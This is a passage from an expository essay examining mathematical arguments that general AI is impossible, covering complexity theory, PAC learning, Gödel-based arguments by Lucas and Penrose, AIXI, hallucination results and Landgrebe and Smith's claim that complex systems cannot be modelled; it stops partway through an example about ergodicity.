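# Mathematical obstacles to general AI: complex behaviour, intractable inference and the limits of learning

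## What a mathematical proof against general AI would have to show

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that matches human ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Most arguments over whether anyone can build one are about engineering problems, such as a lack of money, chips, data or ideas that researchers have yet to find. Several authors make the stronger claim that, for mathematical reasons, general AI is either impossible or would take so long to produce that it is impossible in practice.

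The AI entrepreneur Landgrebe and the philosopher Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that general AI is "for mathematical reasons impossible", because the brain is a complex system and nobody can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer. A group of cognitive scientists, philosophers and computer scientists, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), write in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that they "formally prove" that creating human-level cognition is computationally intractable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose appeal to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. In a passage reproduced in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), Lucas reasons that any consistent system capable of arithmetic contains formulae that it cannot prove but that people can see to be true, so no such system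 is a human mind.

These claims differ more than they seem to. Lucas and Penrose deny that any ordinary computer program could do what a mathematician does. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that such a program may exist but deny that machine learning could find it in a feasible time. Landgrebe and Smith say that a computer could run the right model, but that nobody can obtain it. We have to distinguish several meanings of "impossible" to see what each claim needs.

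### Computable, tractable and hard

In computer science, a problem is a family of questions of the same form. For example, "multiply two whole numbers" is a problem, and 17 × 23 is one instance of it. A problem is computable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly after finitely many steps. It is tractable if some algorithm does so in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n.

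At n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that performs a billion steps a second would finish the first in ten microseconds and the second in about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

Gödel pointed out in 1956 that the gap between what is computable and what is feasible matters even in logic, as Aaronson (2011) recounts in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is computable, because a program can try every string up to that length. But with n = 1,000 and two possible symbols, there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to try, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended.

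Calling polynomial-time algorithms efficient and exponential-time ones inefficient is a convention, and Aaronson acknowledges its oddities. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps does not, although the second is far faster at any realistic input size. In practice, polynomial algorithms have mostly turned out to be usable and exponential ones have not. Still, a proof of intractability is about how running time grows with input size, and does not by itself determine the running time for an input of any particular size.

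For most problems of interest, nobody has proved directly that a polynomial method does not exist, so researchers compare problems with each other instead. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them. A standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding a setting of n true-or-false variables that makes a given logical formula true. Checking one setting is quick, but there are 2ⁿ settings to try. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and SAT is NP-hard.

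Such comparisons use reductions. Suppose that problem A has no tractable method, and that a quick procedure can turn every instance of A into instances of problem B whose answers settle it. Then a tractable method for B would also solve A, so B cannot have one. The argument by van Rooij and colleagues is a reduction of this kind. It works only if the translated instances are instances of B. If they belong to a broader problem that shares B's name, then the broader problem is hard, but B may still be easy.

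Nearly all of these results depend on unproven assumptions. If P, the class of tractable problems, were equal to NP, every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume P ≠ NP, and he finds the assumption reasonable, but nobody has proved it. Cryptography needs assumptions that may be even stronger. An argument against general AI that uses one of these conditional results depends on the same assumptions.

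NP-hardness is also a worst-case property, meaning that it concerns methods that must handle even the hardest inputs of every size. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) uses SAT to show that NP-hardness reveals little about how hard a given input is. If every clause in a SAT formula has at most two variables, the problem is called 2-SAT and can be solved in polynomial time. Average-case results are more informative because they concern typical inputs from a stated distribution, which gives the probability of each input.

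A single instance of a problem has no computational complexity of its own, because for any one formula, some trivial program prints the right answer. "Hard" has a meaning only for a family of inputs of growing size. Human cognition, as evolution left it, looks more like one instance than like a family, so anyone who applies complexity theory to it has to say what the input size n is. Van Rooij and colleagues define n as the length of the description of a situation to which a person might respond.

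### How many examples, and how much computing

AI systems now learn most of what they do from examples, so a barrier might also lie in learning. Valiant (1984) founded the mathematical study of this question in *A Theory of the Learnable*, with a framework now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution D and must produce a rule. The rule need not be perfect, because the sample may be unlucky or miss rare cases, but with probability at least 1 − δ it must err on at most a fraction ε of fresh examples from D. Valiant also required the learner to finish in polynomial time and to succeed whatever D is.

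Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn that holds a huge number of marbles of S different types. He shows that 2h(S + ln h) draws, with h = 100, are enough to be 99% confident that the types in the sample account for at least 99% of the marbles. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever their proportions. The sample may miss a rare type, but this matters little because so few of the marbles are of that type.

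Similar reasoning gives a bound for rules. Let H be a finite set of candidate rules that includes a correct one, and let the learner output any candidate that fits all m of its examples. A bad candidate, one with an error rate above ε, fits a random example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are no more than |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). To bring that chance down to δ it is enough to have

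m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

If H is the set of all programs of up to 1,000 bits, it contains about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs, so ln|H| is about 694. With ε = δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and m is about 100 × 698.5, or roughly 70,000 examples. The number of programs affects m only through its logarithm, so m grows linearly with the maximum program length.

Seventy thousand examples is a small dataset by current standards. The hard step is to "output any candidate that fits". The obvious way to find one is to test up to 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs, which is as hopeless as Gödel's search through all proofs of 1,000 symbols. So even with enough data, finding a program that fits may be infeasible. Learning theorists distinguish the number of examples needed, which they call the sample complexity, from computing time.

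Valiant had already pointed out that, if good ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. A good cipher is quick to compute for anyone who holds the key, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct it from its inputs and outputs. With a 128-bit key there are 2¹²⁸ candidate functions. By the bound above, only about 9,300 examples are enough to pin down a nearly correct one, but finding it would mean breaking the cipher.

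The PAC guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Valiant's definition also requires the learner to succeed on every distribution, so a proof that no such learner exists does not show that learning is hard on the particular distribution someone faces.

### Representing, training and running

Arguments about the limits of neural networks often conflate three questions: whether any network can represent the required function, whether training can find that network, and whether the network can run in acceptable time. The answers can differ. A modest network can represent the cipher and run it quickly, but training on examples will not find that network. For factoring, some network, perhaps an enormous one, represents the function that takes a 1,000-digit number to its prime factors, but nobody knows of one that an ordinary computer could run in a reasonable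 time.

The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in the late 1980s, gives a positive answer on representation. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) state a general form of it in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. It applies to any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and to any continuous activation function σ (the fixed operation inside each artificial neuron) that is not a polynomial. For any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer, g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b), that stays within ε of f everywhere on K. A, b and C hold the network's adjustable numbers. For a function of one variable, a hidden neuron can produce a soft step, two steps make a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights approximate any continuous curve.

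The theorem leaves out nearly everything a builder needs. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) notes that it does not give the number of neurons, or establish whether gradient descent (the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error) will reach the right values, or whether a network trained on finite data will do well on new data. On the number of neurons, *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a result by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir about a function of d variables that a three-layer network of polynomial size can compute, while any two-layer network needs a size exponential in d even to approximate it roughly. But *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) contains a proof that any circuit of elementary operations can be converted into a network whose depth and size follow from those of the circuit. A fast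 algorithm for a task therefore yields a network of manageable size.

Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem and agree that representational capacity is not the bottleneck. They object that the theorem does not show that training will find the parameters, that it covers only fixed functions on bounded domains, and that human behaviour may not be a fixed function. They are right that an existence theorem cannot settle what training will do. This leaves a gap in the optimist's argument, but to establish a barrier to general AI they need a separate result about learning or modelling.

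### Five kinds of impossibility

Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke, in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. The subject there is language models that write text one piece at a time, but the five categories fit general AI as well:

- Uncomputable: no algorithm can do what people do. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems belongs here.
- Intractable: an algorithm exists but takes too long. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thought requires a solution to the frame problem (roughly, working out which of one's beliefs a new event leaves untouched), which is intractable in its general form.
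- Unlearnable: a fast program exists, but no learner can feasibly get to it from data. This is the claim of van Rooij and colleagues.
- Not representable: the model is of a type that cannot express the required function. Guerzhoy puts the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" here, reading it as a comparison with n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. No n-gram model can add two arbitrary whole numbers.
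- Category error: the human ability is not a matter of computation in the first place. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote that training on linguistic form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

Guerzhoy defines unlearnability by the amount of data required, but the proof by van Rooij and colleagues is about polynomial-time learning, so the definition has to cover computing time too.

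Many arguments turn out to be of a different kind than they first seem. Yann LeCun's objection that language models lack an internal model of the world sounds like a point about representation, but universal approximation suggests that a large enough network can represent a world model. The remaining question is whether training on text produces one. How an argument is classified affects what counts as evidence. Bender and Koller predicted that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and beyond any pure language model, and Guerzhoy notes that GPT-3's success would count against this as a claim about learning. But no test score could refute the claim that a machine that gives the right answer still does not mean anything by it.

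Guerzhoy also thinks that arguments from intractability may beg the question when they assume P ≠ NP. The Earth, a physical system, produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a good reply to the claim that no physical process could feasibly produce such a mind. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour, which is not how evolution worked.

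### The applicability premise

A theorem is about objects with exact definitions, such as formal systems, formulas or distributions over strings of bits. General AI has no definition of that kind. So every impossibility argument needs both a theorem and an applicability premise, which is the claim that the problem in the theorem is the one that builders of general AI face.

| Claimants | Mathematical part | Applicability premise |
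| --- | --- | --- |
| Lucas and Penrose | A consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved | People can see such a truth for any system that is supposed to model them |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Low error on one distribution guarantees nothing about a different one | General AI requires a model of the human mind in its changing surroundings |
| van Rooij and colleagues | No tractable method learns from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently | Learning human behaviour is that problem, or one as hard |

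A theorem can be correct but rest on a premise that does not hold for the systems in question. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons, an early type of neural network, cannot represent certain functions. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply to the networks with hidden layers that people went on to build.

Some arguments against general AI assume that it requires more than it does. Landgrebe and Smith's case, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, starts from the premise that general AI requires emulating in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence. The philosopher William Rapaport questions this premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, arguing that general AI may not need a perfect emulation, even if one is out of reach.

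A premise is also doubtful if it would make the theorem rule out human intelligence. General AI has to match people, who do not solve large SAT formulas in their heads. Fodor's argument is open to this objection, since nobody claims that people always solve the frame problem exactly. The argument by van Rooij and colleagues is less open to it, because their theorem concerns the search for a human-like program and holds even if the program itself runs quickly.

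Even researchers who value impossibility theorems find this step troublesome. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected several dozen such results to guide work on AI safety. They concluded that some were too specific or rested on implicit assumptions that limit their use. They qualified one proof that AI is uncontrollable with the remark "under degenerate conditions".

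Guerzhoy argues that a sound premise about learning would require a definition of human-like behaviour precise enough for a proof to apply to it, which nobody has given. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations of the data over others. No learner can master arbitrary functions, but one whose bias suits a structured task may learn that task easily, and human behaviour is highly structured. Guerzhoy does not claim that this structure makes human behaviour learnable, and nobody has proved that it is.

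## Gödel, Turing and the claim that thought cannot be computed

Lucas and Penrose make the most sweeping claim against general AI, because it would rule out every program, no matter how it was found or how long it runs. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose can still allow that thought is some kind of computation, as long as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could not carry it out. The argument relies on results about what programs and formal systems cannot do, the simplest of which can be proved in a few lines.

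### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, which of the two will happen. No program solves it:

1. Suppose that a program H does. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always finishes and correctly reports whether p halts on x.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given a text p, D runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is p itself. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops.
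3. Run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have answered that it would not. If D loops, H must have answered that it would stop.
4. Either way H is wrong about D, so no such H exists.

A table like the one in Panetta's *Diagonalization and Undecidability of the Halting Problem* shows why mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. Each row is a program, each column is the text of a program, and D's row flips every entry on the diagonal.

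| | M₀ | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M₀ | **loops** | halts | loops | halts |
| M₁ | halts | **halts** | halts | halts |
| M₂ | loops | loops | **halts** | loops |
| M₃ | halts | loops | halts | **loops** |
| D | halts | loops | loops | halts |

D differs from every program in the list in at least one column, although the list was supposed to contain all programs.

Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that neither the problem nor the proof is there. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and proved that no program can tell whether a given machine will keep producing digits. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name in 1958. (Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question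 about what function a program computes.)

The theorem rules out a program that always answers and is always right. A program that is never wrong is easy to write if it may also answer "don't know". It could run p for a million steps, report "halts" if p stops and "runs forever" if p returns exactly to an earlier state, and otherwise answer "don't know".

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can apply mechanically. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system F that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some statements in its language can be neither proved nor disproved in F (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*).

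Gödel built a statement about numbers that amounts to "this statement is not provable in F". There is an equivalent construction with programs. Let G be a program that searches all the proofs in F for a proof that G never halts, and stops if it finds one. Suppose that F contains such a proof. Then G finds it and stops. But F can check any finite run of a program step by step, so F also proves that G halts, and F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, the search never ends, and "G never halts" is true but unprovable in F. (To show that F cannot disprove the statement either, one needs to assume slightly more than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed that extra assumption in 1936 by using a different statement.)

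A statement that is unprovable in F may still be provable in another system. For example, Goodstein's theorem, which concerns certain sequences of whole numbers, cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, but mathematicians have proved it using stronger axioms.

Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. F can reproduce the reasoning above, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G never halts". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove that G never halts, which we have just seen it cannot do.

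### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, gets from Gödel's theorem to the mind in four steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. We could write these down as rules and axioms, so everything the machine can produce as true is a theorem of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
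3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and is not that machine.

Lucas argues that adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms does not solve the problem, because it makes a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Adding a rule that generates infinitely many Gödel sentences does not help either, because the enlarged system still has a finite description and Gödel's construction applies to it again. Turing had objected that a person can outdo only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas considers one enough, because he wants to show that minds and machines differ and does not claim that minds are better overall.

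This makes the argument a rather weak barrier to general AI, even if it is correct. Lucas accepts that people will be able to build machines that simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and he calls the Gödel question, which they would get wrong, "niggling". A system that matched people at everything except recognising its own Gödel sentence would be missing very little. He also allows that a complex enough machine might get the question right, but he would then say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine.

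Penrose's first version, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), is close to Lucas's. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises the newer one from *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning, and let F′ be F plus the statement that I am F. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. If I am F, then F′ is sound too, so I know that its Gödel sentence is true. F′ cannot prove that sentence. But if I am F, then F′ can prove whatever I can establish on that supposition. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning. Penrose inferred that the brain must use uncomputable physics, perhaps through quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein structures inside cells.

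### Knowing that the system is consistent

The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960, disputes the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, the sentence is true. F can prove this too, so the person outdoes the machine only if the person also knows that F is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it highly implausible that people can always tell whether a formal system is consistent, and reports a wide consensus that these arguments fail.

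Lucas's argument requires people to recognise that a system is consistent, which can be as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics. For example, Peano arithmetic with Fermat's Last Theorem added as an axiom is consistent only if the theorem is true. If the theorem were false, arithmetic could check a counterexample, which would contradict the new axiom. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. In 1961 nobody had a proof of the theorem, so nobody could have seen that this system's Gödel sentence was true.

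Experts also misjudge systems they designed themselves. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had designed. Kleene and Rosser later proved that the system was inconsistent.

Lucas anticipated the problem. He argued that we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think at all, and that informal arguments from outside a system can give good reason to believe it consistent. Later he pointed to Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof for arithmetic. But assuming that we are consistent does not mean we know it, and Lucas admitted that the principles used in such a proof have to be consistent too. A machine can also use Gentzen's principles if someone adds them to its axioms.

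The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded more modestly in 1967 that a person may be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one. The system behind a mathematician's judgement might be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help write the sentence, which is mechanical given a full description of the system, but they would still have to find out whether the system was consistent.

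Penrose's newer version has the same weakness, because it assumes that I know my reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers identified this as its most vulnerable step. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which contained an error that nobody exposed until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only what they hold to be "unassailably" true has to be sound. McDermott found this too vague, and it is hard to see how mathematicians in the 1880s could have told from their own reasoning that Kempe's theorem did not yet count as unassailable.

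Gödel himself was more careful, concluding in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first for philosophical reasons, but recognised that his theorems are compatible with either.

### Machines that make mistakes

Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves even its own Gödel sentence, and the argument, which needs a sentence the system cannot prove, does not apply. Lucas objects that people drop contradictions when they notice them and will not assert just anything. He compares human inconsistencies to the occasional malfunctions of a machine that normally works, and argues that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

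I think the best reply is Turing's, which he gave in 1947, before Lucas wrote. In a lecture quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorems don't limit the intelligence of a machine that sometimes gives wrong answers, and mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods.

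A simple program shows why self-correction matters. Given any other program, it first reports "runs forever" and starts simulating that program. If the simulated program halts, it changes its report to "halts". It revises each report at most once, and its final report is always correct, even for the program G built from any consistent system F. This does not contradict the halting theorem, because nobody can tell in general whether a report of "runs forever" is final. Every step is mechanical, but no formal system has exactly these final reports as its theorems. So the first step of Lucas's argument fails for machines that can withdraw what they have asserted. This program is not intelligent, though, and there are harder questions it cannot answer.

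### An uncomputable ideal of intelligence

Some researchers have defined ideal intelligence in a way that makes it uncomputable, which might look like another barrier. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program a weight of about one in a million, so simple environments count for most.

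Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is designed to do as well as possible by this kind of standard. It starts from all programs q that might be generating its experience. Suppose that the agent's actions are a₁…aₘ and that it receives observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The weight of that history is

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

summed over every program q, of length ℓ(q), that outputs those observations and rewards when given those actions. At step k, planning as far as step m, AIXI chooses

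aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w.

It adds up the rewards in each possible future, weights each sum by the programs that fit both the past and that future, and takes the action with the highest total. It assumes that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

Neither K nor w is computable, because both depend on which programs will eventually produce a given output, and determining that is a form of the halting problem. But w can be approximated from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding 2^(−ℓ(q)) for each program q that reproduces the history. The total rises towards w without passing it, although in general nobody knows how far below w it still is.

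Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each at most t steps. It needs on the order of t · 2ˡ steps per decision, so the remaining obstacle is running time. In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues reduced the running time by using a much smaller class of prediction models and sampling possible futures at random. Their agent learned several toy games, including tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man, without being told the rules. The agent is far from general AI, but people are generally intelligent without implementing AIXI.

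### Must language models make things up?

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024) apply the diagonal argument to language models in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a hallucination as any answer that differs from the correct one. They list the models as h₀, h₁, h₂, … and the possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂, …, then define the correct answer to sᵢ as something other than what hᵢ answers. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to sᵢ has to differ from the answers of all the models h₀ to hᵢ, each model is wrong infinitely often. The list can include every stage in the training of a single model, so more training does not prevent these errors.

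The proof is correct, but it defines the true answers so that they contradict the models. Facts such as the capital of France are not defined that way, and the theorem does not prevent a model from getting every capital right. However, any model that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many halting questions, whose answers are fixed independently of the model. If it made only finitely many errors, a lookup table could correct them, and the corrected model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

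The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues observe that a system with a database of known answers and a calculator could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything else. They do find that training a model only to predict text creates statistical pressure towards errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they show that such a model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. They also blame tests that give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, which makes guessing the best policy.

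Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and give one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p > t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. How often a model has to abstain depends on what it has learned, and the diagonal argument provides no estimate of that.

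### Do the same theorems bind people?

The diagonal argument against language models applies equally to people. Given a person's answers to all possible questions, we can define the correct answer to each as something else, so that the person is always wrong. This holds even if human thought is uncomputable. Computability is needed only to make the list of correct answers computable as well.

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley applied self-reference to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he is inconsistent, and if he cannot, it is a truth that others can see but he cannot assert. This puts him in much the same position as the machine.

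Whether the halting theorem applies to people depends on whether their thinking is computable, which is the point in dispute. But people show no sign of being able to solve the halting problem in general. For example, a program that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem can be written in a few lines, but mathematicians needed about 350 years to prove that it never halts.

Newer arguments of this type have the same difficulty. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's theorem with chaos theory to argue that no algorithmic agent can work out, for every environment, how far ahead its own predictions stay accurate. The proof is only a sketch, and even if the result holds, it does not distinguish humans from machines, because human forecasters have no such universal method either.

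A function must also have infinitely many possible inputs to be uncomputable, because a program can store the answers for any finite number of inputs in a table. The philosopher David Boyer argued in 1983 that everything a person ever says is finite, so a machine could reproduce it. Lucas replied that the issue is what a living person could do, including things they never actually do. But if a person's senses can distinguish only finitely many signals in a lifetime of limited length, one table could list the person's response, or the probability of each response, at every point in every possible life. Nobody could build a table that large, so creating a general AI would require finding a far more compact description of how people respond.

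## The claim that complex systems such as the brain cannot be modelled

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody will ever find such a description. They are materialists who accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so they need neither Gödel's theorems nor uncomputable physics. In the first edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument in numbered steps, which in slightly condensed form are:

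1. General AI needs technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate in software the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, we need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
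6. So nobody can emulate it, and general AI is impossible.

The second edition keeps this core argument. "Impossible" here means that the obstacle is mathematical, as with the halting problem, and that no future hardware or data will remove it. The book compares general AI to a perpetual motion machine. It also applies the argument to animals, denying that a machine could ever match the general cognition of a crow, and *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) extends the claim to bees.

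They do not require a perfect model. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) quotes their definitions in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. A model is "synoptic" if someone can use it to engineer or emulate the system, and "adequate" if its errors don't matter for its purpose.

### Seven properties of a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as a steam engine or the solar system, whose behaviour engineers can predict from physics and logic. A neural network is also a logic system in this sense, however many parameters it has, because it is an algorithm running on a computer.

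Landgrebe and Smith identify complex systems by seven properties, and Simon (2023) explains each in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. One property involves phase space, the set of all states a system can be in, with a dimension for each variable that describes the system. The examples of the child, the playground and the housefly below are Landgrebe and Smith's own.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
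| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary character | Elements come and go, and new kinds of behaviour appear | A child learns to walk, then to play tag |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of elements play different roles | Enzymes and the molecules they act on in a cell |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act together | Gravity and electromagnetic forces in the human body |
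| Non-ergodic phase space | Averages over the possible states do not predict the system's path | Children in a playground, whose patterns of play can change at any time |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium | A hurricane over warm water |
| Context-dependence | The system behaves differently in different surroundings | A housefly trapped behind a window pane |
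| Chaos | Small initial differences grow into large ones | A double pendulum |

Each property makes modelling harder. For example, a model that describes children only by their positions and speeds will fail when they start to play tag, because it has no variable for who is "it".

But Landgrebe and Smith also describe complex systems as ones nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport points out that this makes the fourth premise true almost by definition. Whether human intelligence is complex in that sense would then be an open question. If the seven properties define a complex system instead, the brain plausibly qualifies, but the fourth premise needs a proof that no system with these properties has an adequate model.

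The book briefly attempts such a proof, arguing that any program that runs on a computer is a process in a logic system and so can only be a model of a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses what a model is with what it represents. He gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple, fixed rules, where one generally has to run a pattern to find out what it will do. He thinks such a program arguably has all seven properties if we look for drivenness and force overlay inside the simulated world.

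Landgrebe and Smith answer that programs of this kind only mimic some of the output of a complex system. This reply is surprising because their own definition, quoted by Rapaport, says the aim of an emulation is "to mimic behaviour". For most of their case for the fourth premise, they review the known types of model and find each inadequate. This is evidence that the problem is hard, but it does not rule out untried types of model.

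### The application to conversation

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) say that general AI must be able to hold a conversation on any subject. They give three reasons why no machine could learn to do this.

The first argument is that conversation does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. For example, it lacks the Markov property, which requires the probabilities for the next step to depend only on the present state, because a reply may depend on a remark made an hour earlier. But a process that depends on its last 1,000 steps becomes a Markov process if we count all 1,000 as its present state. Language models do something similar when they compute the next word from thousands of earlier ones.

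The second argument is that conversations vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could ever collect enough examples. It holds that recorded interviews are too stylised, and that requests to Siri or Alexa are only people talking to machines. However, the number of possible conversations does not determine how many examples a learner needs. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose two 20-digit numbers to add, but people learn addition from a tiny fraction of them. In the PAC bound above, the number of examples depends on the length of the rule, and nobody knows how long the rule for conversation is.

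The third reason is that much of what speakers mean is implicit, so a model cannot learn enough from their words alone. This is true of any single transcript. A reader uses background knowledge to fill in the rest, and how much of that knowledge a model can get from other data is an empirical question.

In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith also argued that training samples must come from a standard mathematical family of distributions, or from one that can be reliably estimated, and that conversations provide neither. But the PAC bound holds for any distribution, as long as the examples are independent and new ones come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith have a better case when they argue that the distribution itself keeps changing, which they try to show using the concept of ergodicity.

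### Averages over time and averages over runs

A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. For a quantity X(t) that changes with time, this means that

lim_{T→∞} (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

for almost every run. The left-hand side follows a single run for ever, and E[X] is the average over all runs. The equation holds if nobody can divide the phase space into two regions, each with a positive probability, that the system never leaves. If there are two such regions, a run that starts in one of them never visits the other, and its average may reflect only the first. In their essay of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith call a process non-ergodic if the time average has no limit, or if it differs from E[X] with positive probability.

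They illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player flips a fair coin, and their wealth is multiplied by 1.5 on heads or 0.6 on tails. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times the stake.

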